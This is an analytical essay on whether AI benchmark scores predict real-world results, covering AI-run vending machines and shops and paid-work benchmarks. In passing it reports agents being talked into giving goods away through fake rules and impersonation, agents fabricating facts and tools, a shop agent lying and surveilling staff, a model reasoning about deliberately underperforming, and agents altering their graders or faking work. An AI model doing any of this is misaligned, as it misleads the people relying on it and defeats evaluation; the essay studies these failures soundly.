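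Many failures began with a small mistake about deliveries. A model would treat an order as delivered on the morning it was due and, instead of waiting a few hours as a person would, tell the helper to stock goods that had not arrived. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then tried to report the $2 fee it was still being charged to the FBI as a crime. Running out of memory doesn't explain these breakdowns well, because the day a model's memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the day its sales stopped (0.17).

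The score also favoured models that bought too much, since it counted unsold stock at full cost. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of restocking it from the storeroom. Of the ten runs by the two leading models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

### Claude's first month in a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the real shop was partly simulated.

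The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others had joined in, and Claudius had quoted prices without checking its costs. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and gave some goods away. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to the codes, but was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

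The model also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

The same weaknesses appeared in other offices and with other models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines at AI companies and similar firms, where six models had served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 of goods. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help. One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Another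 agent, running on GPT-5, described in detail a tool it did not have for filling Amazon shopping carts.

### Better tools and tougher customers

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius a web browser, software for tracking customers, and a display of what each item had cost. It also added an agent to act as chief executive and another to design branded merchandise. Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), finds that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. By then the business had also opened in New York and London.

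One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before making an offer. Adding a chief executive helped less. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

The model, the tools and the instructions all changed, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from a better model. Anthropic also reports that the employees who shopped there had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

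Claudius often made mistakes when employees tried something new. Claudius and its chief executive agent were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee work as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about the votes and announced that an employee had become chief executive.

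In November 2025 Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* attack both versions of the system. The newspaper reported, in a passage quoted by the newsletter NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, that within days Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that reporters had persuaded it to buy for marketing. In another passage, quoted by the website FlowingData, Claudius cut every price to zero after a journalist cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging. According to *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), the business lost hundreds of dollars and was bankrupt after three weeks.

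### Shops open to the public

Andon Labs opened two larger businesses in April 2026. One is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, with the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff, but it also made scheduling errors and large unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

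By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, a loss of about $8,000 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The stock included board games, random paperbacks and soap dispensers. A clerk told another publication that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

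The other business is a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first month or so and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona arranged electricity, a permit for outdoor seating and accounts with bakeries. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and, according to Willison (2026), 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of Mona's limited memory.

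These losses are weak evidence that an AI system manages a shop worse than a person would. New businesses often lose money at first, some of the café's spending went on setting up, and there is no similar human-run shop to compare with either one. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café's first two weeks much more favourably. Specific mistakes, such as buying eggs that nobody could cook, are more informative because a competent manager would avoid them.

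### What the simulator had left out

Some of the failures in real shops had already appeared in the original simulator, while others could not have happened there:

| Failure in a real shop | In the original simulator |
|---|---|
| Giving discounts or free goods to people who ask | Impossible, because customers were a formula |
| Obeying fake rules or false claims of authority | Absent, because no customers or staff wrote to the agent |
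| Offering illegal contracts or wages | Not scored, because only money and stock counted |
| Selling below cost | Possible, but no customer pressed for a lower price |
| Buying goods already in stock | Observed in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run |
| Raising the alarm over something that had not happened | Observed in several runs |

The simulator therefore gave good warning that agents could become confused. Claude's emails to the FBI in the simulation and Claudius's attempts to email the security team in the real shop both followed from a mistake about the facts. But the simulator did not predict the losses that began in conversation, which were among the largest in the offices. The simulated customers were even easier to serve than the simulated patients who described their symptoms too well.

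A simple model shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose a share q of customers talk the agent out of goods worth L, and each of the others brings in a profit of m. Then

average profit per customer = (1 − q) × m − q × L.

If m is $1 and L is $50, the shop breaks even when q is 1/51, or about 2%. In the simulator q was zero, so even a million runs would have provided no information about L.

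In the offices q was unusually high. Andon Labs reports that on most days people at every site tried several times to fool the agent, and acknowledges that this may make the trials less realistic. The newsroom was a more extreme case. Stern, the *Journal* reporter who wrote about the trial, describes colleagues who worked together to outsmart the agent. A machine in a railway station would probably meet far fewer such people, at least until one of them posted a successful trick online. Customers also wouldn't need the computing power that went into beating KataGo, since a made-up company rule was enough to fool the agent.

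Unclear authority is a separate problem, because even an honest agent with good business sense can obey the wrong person. Some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only people's names, so it had little chance of telling the two accounts apart. Because a person still had to approve each purchase, no order went through, and the shops' financial records understate what the agents would have lost on their own.

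Other consequences of Luna's decisions don't appear in the store's accounts. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna made false statements about the store, watched employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. A score based on money would be the same whether or not the dismissal was fair.

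### Whether later simulations predict more

Andon Labs has since added some of the missing difficulties. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a full simulated year and includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, so a model no longer gains by piling up stock. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, though it calculated this figure rather than having a person play.

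In another version of the simulation, several models run competing vending machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Simulations can include broken promises, but a rival AI that breaks promises may differ from customers who joke and invent rules.

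*AutoVend* (2026) lists other benchmarks that simulate online stores and a supermarket, and notes that such tests score the agent mainly on its accumulated financial results. Unless the designers add a penalty, an agent can break employment law without lowering its score.

It is still unclear whether the newer simulations predict real results better. Newer models scored higher in simulation while Anthropic's own shop stopped losing money in most weeks. The two trends agree, but this is weak evidence because the shop also gained better tools and less determined customers. A Claude model made a large profit in simulation, while Luna lost $40,000. But Luna has staff, a lease and a whole shop to fill, so its losses are little help in judging how well Vending-Bench 2 predicts the profits of a vending machine.

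A fairer test would put the same model, with the same tools, in charge of simulated machines and several real ones, and record the predicted profits before the real machines opened. Some of the sites would have ordinary customers, and a person would run similar machines nearby. Andon Labs may soon have many more real businesses to study. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a company over to its agents. Their results would be useful, but people will probably volunteer businesses they expect an AI system to run well, and failures may be harder to find afterwards.

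## What separated the results that carried over from those that did not

The vending machine simulation had no customers who haggled or lied, and some of the real shops' largest losses came from such customers. In most of the other cases, too, something differed between the test setting and the deployment setting, but developers had rarely measured the difference in advance:

| Case | What differed in deployment | Measured in advance? | What happened to performance |
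|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs | An opponent who searched for weaknesses | No | KataGo, stronger than any human, lost 97% of its games to the attacker |
| Mathematical proofs | Nothing for the theorem itself, but most other work has slower feedback | Only between benchmarks | The theorems hold everywhere, while the skill spread to some subjects more than others |
| Robots trained in simulation | Camera images, contact and motors | For Swift yes, for the end-to-end home robot no | Swift flew at champion level, while the end-to-end home robot succeeded in only 23% of attempts in real homes |
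| Self-driving cars | Rare events, new roads, whole-fleet problems | Partly, over years of supervised driving | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but new faults at school buses, floods and closed lanes |
| Medical advice | People who left out symptoms and had to choose among suggestions | No | Models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, their users in under 34.5% |
| Software fixes | Maintainers who judged more than the tests | No | Maintainers would accept about 58% of passing patches, after adjustment |
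| Long research tasks | Messier tasks, and staff who knew the code | Partly | Horizons were perhaps 9 to 20 times shorter inside OpenAI, but grew at a similar pace |
| Shops | Customers who bargained, joked and lied | No | One Claude model quadrupled its money in simulation, and another lost money in the first real shop |

Results held up best where somebody had measured how the test differed from deployment before relying on the result. This doesn't prove that the measuring helped, because teams that measure may be more careful in other ways, or may work on problems where the differences are easy to find. The cases suggest some criteria for judging a test result, though each has exceptions.

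### Measuring the differences

An analyst has to decide what a claim is about before measuring how two settings differ. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish things people can observe directly from abstract qualities, which they call constructs. "Maintainers will merge this agent's patches" is about something people can count. "This agent is a good software engineer" is about a construct, so it needs extra evidence that fixing bugs represents the rest of an engineer's work. An analyst can list the ways a project differs from the benchmark and check each one for the claim about patches, but the list for the claim about engineers has no obvious end.

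Correcting just two measured errors made a simulator accurate enough to train the racing drone Swift to fly at champion level.

OpenAI's robot hand is a counterexample to the criterion. It could handle a real Rubik's cube although nobody had measured most of the differences between the simulated hand and the real one, because its training had covered a huge range of possible differences. The criterion is also limited because developers can measure only the differences they have thought of or encountered. Waymo had driven on public roads for years without discovering that a power cut could cause more requests for help from its cars than its staff could answer.

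### What counts as success

In mathematics and driving, the test and the deployment setting had the same standard of success. A proof that Lean accepts is valid wherever it is used, and a crash is a failure in any city. In software and medicine, the standards differed. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for paid work, points out that automatic checks show only whether work meets the requirements their tests cover, and it treats expert judgement as the reference for open-ended professional work. One benchmark it describes, MCP-Atlas, passes an answer if a language model finds at least 75% of the required facts in it, but an employer might well reject a report that lacked a quarter of them.

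A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how much harm a failure does. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes an entire branch of a project's code. The paper also mentions customer-service agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

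The average loss per task is

average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₖLₖ,

where pᵢ is the chance of failure type i and Lᵢ is what it costs. Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of tasks. If every failure of the first agent costs $10, its average loss is $1 per task. If one in ten of the second agent's failures costs $10,000 and the rest cost $10, its average loss is about $101. A benchmark that counts only failures would give the two agents the same score.

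A result can still be useful when the benchmark's standard differs from the one applied in deployment. Maintainers rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, but they would presumably have rejected nearly all the patches that failed them. A buyer can use such a test to discard bad work, as long as someone then examines the rest.

### Users, opponents and graders

Simulated patients described their symptoms better than real patients do, and simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. Developers can still use simulated people if they have compared them with real people, but the comparison can go out of date.

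The Center for AI Safety found this when it built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, its benchmark of freelance projects. Human evaluators normally decide whether a client would accept an AI agent's work. The automated judge was itself an AI agent, which opened the AI's work and the professional's and gave a verdict. Its developers adjusted one threshold so that it accepted about as much work from four older models as the human evaluators had. They then tried it on two newer models:

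| Models | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging these projects requires skill with professional software, which is what AI agents are worst at. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A grader has to open the 3D model to notice this. The older AI models may have produced fewer convincing fakes, in which case the judge's weakness would not have mattered when its developers set the threshold.

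Real people aren't always a representative sample either. The employees and journalists who tested Anthropic's shop tried much harder to cheat it than most customers would. The thousands of people who played OpenAI Five had only four days to look for weaknesses. Evaluators therefore need testers whose motives and opportunities are similar to those of people in the deployment setting.

### Enough cases, and varied ones

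The number of cases a test needs depends on how rare the important failures are. By the rule of three, a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1.25%. That rate is acceptable for logos, which a client can send back, but not for drug doses. Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its rate of serious crashes with human drivers', but not enough to compare death rates. Mathematics is the exception, because one checked proof establishes a theorem.

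A large sample of similar cases can still miss a serious weakness, and about three years of ordinary games against KataGo missed one. Deliberately varying the cases finds more, as the attack on KataGo did by searching for the play it handled worst. OpenAI used variation in training, where its robot hand practiced in thousands of randomly altered simulations. But testers can vary only what they know how to vary. One Go program learned to beat every attacker used in its training, then lost to a new one that used a variant of the same trick.

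Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that an average score is not enough to describe a model, and that evaluators should report how its success rate changes with difficulty. Suppose two models each complete half of a test. One completes all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while the other completes half of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones, with no clear pattern. A company can safely use the first model for easy work, but it can't predict which easy tasks the second will fail.

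This proposal needs a measure of how hard a task is for the machine, and human working time is not always a good one. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on Remote Labor Index projects that took professionals longer. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

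### Evidence from the deployment setting

Field evidence can show whether higher scores go with better outcomes, which Salaudeen and colleagues call predictive validity. Waymo's crash counts and insurance claims are this kind of evidence, as are the patient outcomes from the Kenyan clinics. The patient outcomes changed the conclusion about AI Consult, because it clearly improved clinicians' notes but the trial could not show that more patients recovered.

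Field evidence can mislead too. OpenAI's record of completed research tasks covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. A record can also go out of date suddenly, as Waymo's record around school buses did when a software update introduced a fault. A company that relies on field evidence therefore has to collect new evidence after every substantial change.

### Levels, rankings and trends

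A simple equation shows why claims about levels, rankings and trends need different support. Let x be a system's score in the test setting and y its result in the deployment setting, and suppose that

y = a + b x + e,

where a and b are constants and e is whatever the score fails to predict. To predict the level of y, a buyer has to know a and b, and only data from deployment can supply them. To rank two systems, the buyer needs only a positive b and values of e that are small compared with b times the difference in scores. To predict a trend, a forecaster also needs a and b to stay roughly the same for systems that nobody has built yet.

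Image classifiers often fit this equation well. Researchers speak of "accuracy on the line" when models that do better on data like their training data also do better on data from elsewhere. Classifiers retrained on ImageNot fit this description because their ranking stayed the same while their accuracies changed. Salaudeen and colleagues add that methods raising scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on a new, real-world task.

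Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes how a model trained on chest X-rays to recognise pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, learned to look for chest tubes instead. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a tube, which doctors insert after they have made the diagnosis.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that half of the images show a collapsed lung, that 80% of those include a tube, and that no healthy image does. A model that detects only tubes is right about 80% of the collapsed lungs and all the healthy ones, for 90% accuracy overall. A second model, based on the lung itself, is 85% accurate. New patients don't have tubes yet, so the first model misses every collapsed lung and its accuracy falls to 50%, while the second stays at 85%.

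Stanford researchers Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo conclude that a benchmark on which accuracy stays on the line is a poor test of whether models rely on such shortcuts. If a model can use every association in its training data and still do well on the new data, none of those associations is misleading there. Many of the image datasets they examined from two popular collections, DomainBed and WILDS, had this problem. They also found misleading associations in a collection of two million online comments, so such associations are not limited to images.

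They advise preferring benchmarks on which the pattern fails, and not averaging results across datasets, because the average can hide the result on the dataset that matters. This makes sense for medical diagnosis, where relying on a shortcut could be disastrous. But the pattern might also fail because a benchmark's labels are full of mistakes, so its failure alone doesn't make a benchmark good.

Rankings of language models vary more with the choice of test. Dhar and colleagues compared scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that the better model on one was not necessarily better on the other. People may prefer a friendly, well-organised answer from a model that is bad at puzzles. A ranking can only carry over if both tests reward some of the same things. One of the simulated driving tests rewarded copying a human driver and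 the other rewarded driving safely, and b was negative.

The automated judge of freelance work ranked the models similarly to people, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, but it accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as people did. Its developers consider it useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work AI can do.

Claims about trends need evidence about whether the relation between benchmark scores and performance in deployment changes over time. For AI-written software fixes, test scores and maintainers' acceptance both rose, but METR's data were too noisy to show whether acceptance was rising more slowly.

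### When tests understate ability

One success shows that a system can do something, but not how often. A failure doesn't show that it can't, since even an agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). More attempts can reduce this uncertainty, but they don't help if the test itself limits the agent's performance.

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs, or step-by-step records of agents' actions, and combined their findings with other evaluators' reports. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks. Supplying a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. Scoring faults led two benchmarks to understate Claude models' performance by 16% and 17%. Other tests counted refusals as inability. In one case, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions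 wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

Faulty tests especially distort measures of reliability. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. They found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led the benchmark to understate leading agents' performance on this measure by nearly 50%. For example, if faults spoil 13% of attempts at random, even a perfect agent will pass all five only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

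Logs also show that some scores are too high. Some agents found the answers to security challenges in blog posts, and others read later versions of the code they were meant to fix or altered the program that graded them. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a score is too low just because the agent had poor tools, or too high just because the task was artificial. Reading a sample of the logs would often show which problem is larger.

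Limits on time and money can also lower scores. The first evaluations on the Remote Labor Index gave agents one hour for projects that had taken freelancers an average of 29 hours. According to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), few of the necessary programs were installed. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a spending limit of $30 per project. The evaluators later allowed up to 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it approved the work or the money ran out.

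*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, has a five-hour limit. The limit made little difference, since only 3.8% of runs reached it. The paper attributes about three-quarters of the failures of one system, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, to misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. More time would probably not have helped much with these.

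The lack of human help is harder to interpret. Brand and Burnham note that agents in such tests get one set of instructions and hand in one result, whereas real workers ask questions and receive feedback. An agent might do better if it could ask a client what they meant, but it might do worse because a client who changes their mind is harder to satisfy than fixed instructions. The model did worse in conversation with the British chatbot users than it did alone.

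### Three benchmarks of paid work

Three benchmarks try to reduce the distance between tests and paid work by using the kinds of tasks that professionals do. GDPval comes from OpenAI and covers 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and Agents' Last Exam from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley. Their best scores are far apart:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
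|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Devised by experts | Finished freelance projects | Projects that experts had finished |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, video, design, audio | Work in professional software, from finance to engineering |
| Human working time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| Grader | Experts who compare it with a person's work | Evaluators who compare it with a person's work | Mostly scripts that check the files |
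| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 45.9% (autumn 2026) |

The different dates explain only part of the spread, because models of the same generation do much worse on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than on GDPval or Agents' Last Exam. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. GPT-5.5 later scored 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam and 6.25% on the Remote Labor Index.

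Brand and Burnham offered two explanations for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index: its projects take people longer, and models are generally weaker at images and sound than at text. The Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on the longer projects within the benchmark, which weakens the first explanation. The second fits the failures better. Scale AI reports that 45.6% of failed projects in the early evaluations were of poor quality, often amateurish or "child-like", and that 35.7% were incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing. A project could have both faults. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data.

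#### GDPval

In GDPval, an expert sees two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a person, and says which is better. Epoch AI describes the result as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. With the same share of ties, a model only as good as the professionals would win half of the remaining 86%, or 43%, and score 57%. By the experts' judgement, GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore already better than the professionals on these tasks.

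But each task comes with everything the worker needs and can't find on the web, and none depends on a company's habits or an unfinished conversation. About 5% ask for a forecast or analysis as of a date that has since passed, such as a study of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model that can search the web now has the benefit of hindsight. The score supports the claim that a good model can produce a competitive draft when someone has specified the task well. It does not mean that AI could do 74% of anyone's job, because somebody still has to specify the tasks, which the benchmark doesn't test.

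More recent GDPval results allow only rankings. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models' answers to the same tasks with one another and gives each model a chess-style Elo rating. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the scale assigns 1600 to a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. By the usual Elo formula,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)),

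Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model. An employer can't infer from this how often either model's work would be acceptable, because the scale is anchored to a model instead of a person. The next two models scored 1857 and 1856, well within the margin of error, so a buyer should treat the top three as equal.

#### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to what a client cares about. Evaluators decide whether the AI's work satisfies the client's instructions at least as well as the freelancer's work, so that a reasonable client would accept it. A second freelancer would presumably fail some of these comparisons too, so human performance is probably below 100%.

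Scale AI reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems. When almost every project fails, evaluators agree mostly by rejecting projects. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. How often evaluators agree on successful projects would be a better measure of the grading.

The benchmark includes 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. It leaves out projects that need physical work, long-term evaluation or direct contact with the client. A score of 15.8% is therefore evidence only that the best agent tested could finish about one in six self-contained projects of this kind. With 240 projects, the true rate could be from about 12% to 21%.

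This rate may still be too low to replace freelancers cheaply. The evaluators let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt reached that limit, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average price of $633 for the human version. The actual cost was probably lower, because the evaluators set the limit high enough that few projects would reach it. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the one result in six that was acceptable. Agents that improve a draft under a person's supervision could be useful at much lower success rates, but this benchmark does not test that kind of work.

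#### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam uses programs instead of human graders. Each agent works on a virtual computer and leaves its results in a folder, and a program compares them with an expert's version that the agent can't see. In the most common design, the work scores zero if it fails a basic requirement, such as keeping a cutting tool from colliding with anything. Otherwise, the program measures its quality. A task counts as passed only with full marks.

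The benchmark's makers could score work dependably only by choosing tasks with clear goals. They rejected proposals such as "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no program can check whether the result is good, but they accepted the task of reproducing a particular existing game because a program can compare the copy with the original. This choice excludes much of the work in which the client doesn't yet know what they want.

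GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex had the paper's best overall score, 24.0% across 152 tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* gives 26.2% for the same system, apparently from a version with different tasks, since it mentions 59 tasks in the easiest group and the paper has 67. Both figures are out of date. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each.

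The set of tasks changed again between the paper and this version, so the rise from 24.0% to 45.9% may overstate or understate progress by an unknown amount. It is safer to compare models within the new version. Running in Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of the tasks and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed 42.6%, a difference of 15 tasks. The leaders are only three tasks apart, which is too few to show which is best.

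Sun and colleagues chose the name "Last Exam" partly because they think passing it would show that an agent is ready for sustained professional work. The test can't support that conclusion until someone compares its scores with results at work. They also argue that problems with evaluation largely explain AI's limited economic effect so far. That may be partly right, but better benchmarks would not have removed the code review delays that Chen and Stratton found at software firms.

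Results also vary a lot by field. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged between about 55% and 85% of the available marks in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education. Their overall pass rates were similar, at 22.0% for Fable 5 and 24.0% for GPT-5.5, yet Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5 had a larger budget on that index, which may explain some of its lead, but a buyer of design work would still have learned little from the Agents' Last Exam ranking.

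### A forecast that failed within weeks

The Remote Labor Index also shows that a trend can mislead. The best score was 2.5% at launch (Mazeika 2025, *Remote Labor Index*) and still only 4.17% by June 2026. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who works on the benchmark, said in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that she did not expect "a rapid jump". In July the best score rose to 15.8%, though the newsletter Import AI (2026) first reported it as 16.1%.

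Her expectation was a reasonable reading of the scores, but they contained little information. They correspond to six projects out of 240 at launch and ten in June, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More importantly, a score that counts only finished work barely moves while most of the work is far below the standard. Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies from project to project in a bell-shaped curve, and each new generation raises the average by one standard deviation:

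| Average quality, compared with the client's standard | Share of acceptable projects |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below | 0.1% |
| 2 standard deviations below | 2.3% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 15.9% |
| Equal to it | 50% |

Every step is the same size, but the score hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. Real quality need not follow this curve, though the second and third rows happen to be close to the scores at launch and in July. Evaluators' direct comparisons of agents' work had given some warning, since newer models kept beating older ones while the share of acceptable projects stayed near zero.

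Some of the jump may have come from the better tools and larger budgets. Longer time limits and more software were not enough on their own, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had both and scored only 3.75%. The critic agent and higher spending came later, and nobody has published a test of the older models with both. The increase is strong evidence that AI systems, including their tools, can now do more freelance work, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

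### Testing the criteria on new cases

None of the three benchmarks has yet been checked against what happens when paying clients use an agent's work. The closest evidence comes from an employer that tried to automate its own jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the models' work by the same standards as people's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements. That average doesn't show how often the institute could have used the work without changes, because a model can meet most of a task's requirements and still miss an important one.

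The criteria come from the same eight cases, so those cases cannot also confirm them. With several criteria and only eight cases, at least one criterion would probably fit by chance. The sample may also be skewed. It includes only cases in which somebody measured performance both in the test setting and in deployment, and people may be more likely to investigate a deployment when it goes badly or when a company has good news to publish.

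A fair test of the criteria would use them to predict results in advance. For instance, they imply that a high GDPval score should overstate how often clients accept a model's work by more than a high Remote Labor Index score does, because GDPval's experts choose the better of two documents, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work. To check this, a company could randomly assign ordinary new jobs to agents and freelancers, let clients talk to whoever is doing the work, and record which work they pay for. If GDPval predicted acceptance better, the criterion about the meaning of success would need revising.
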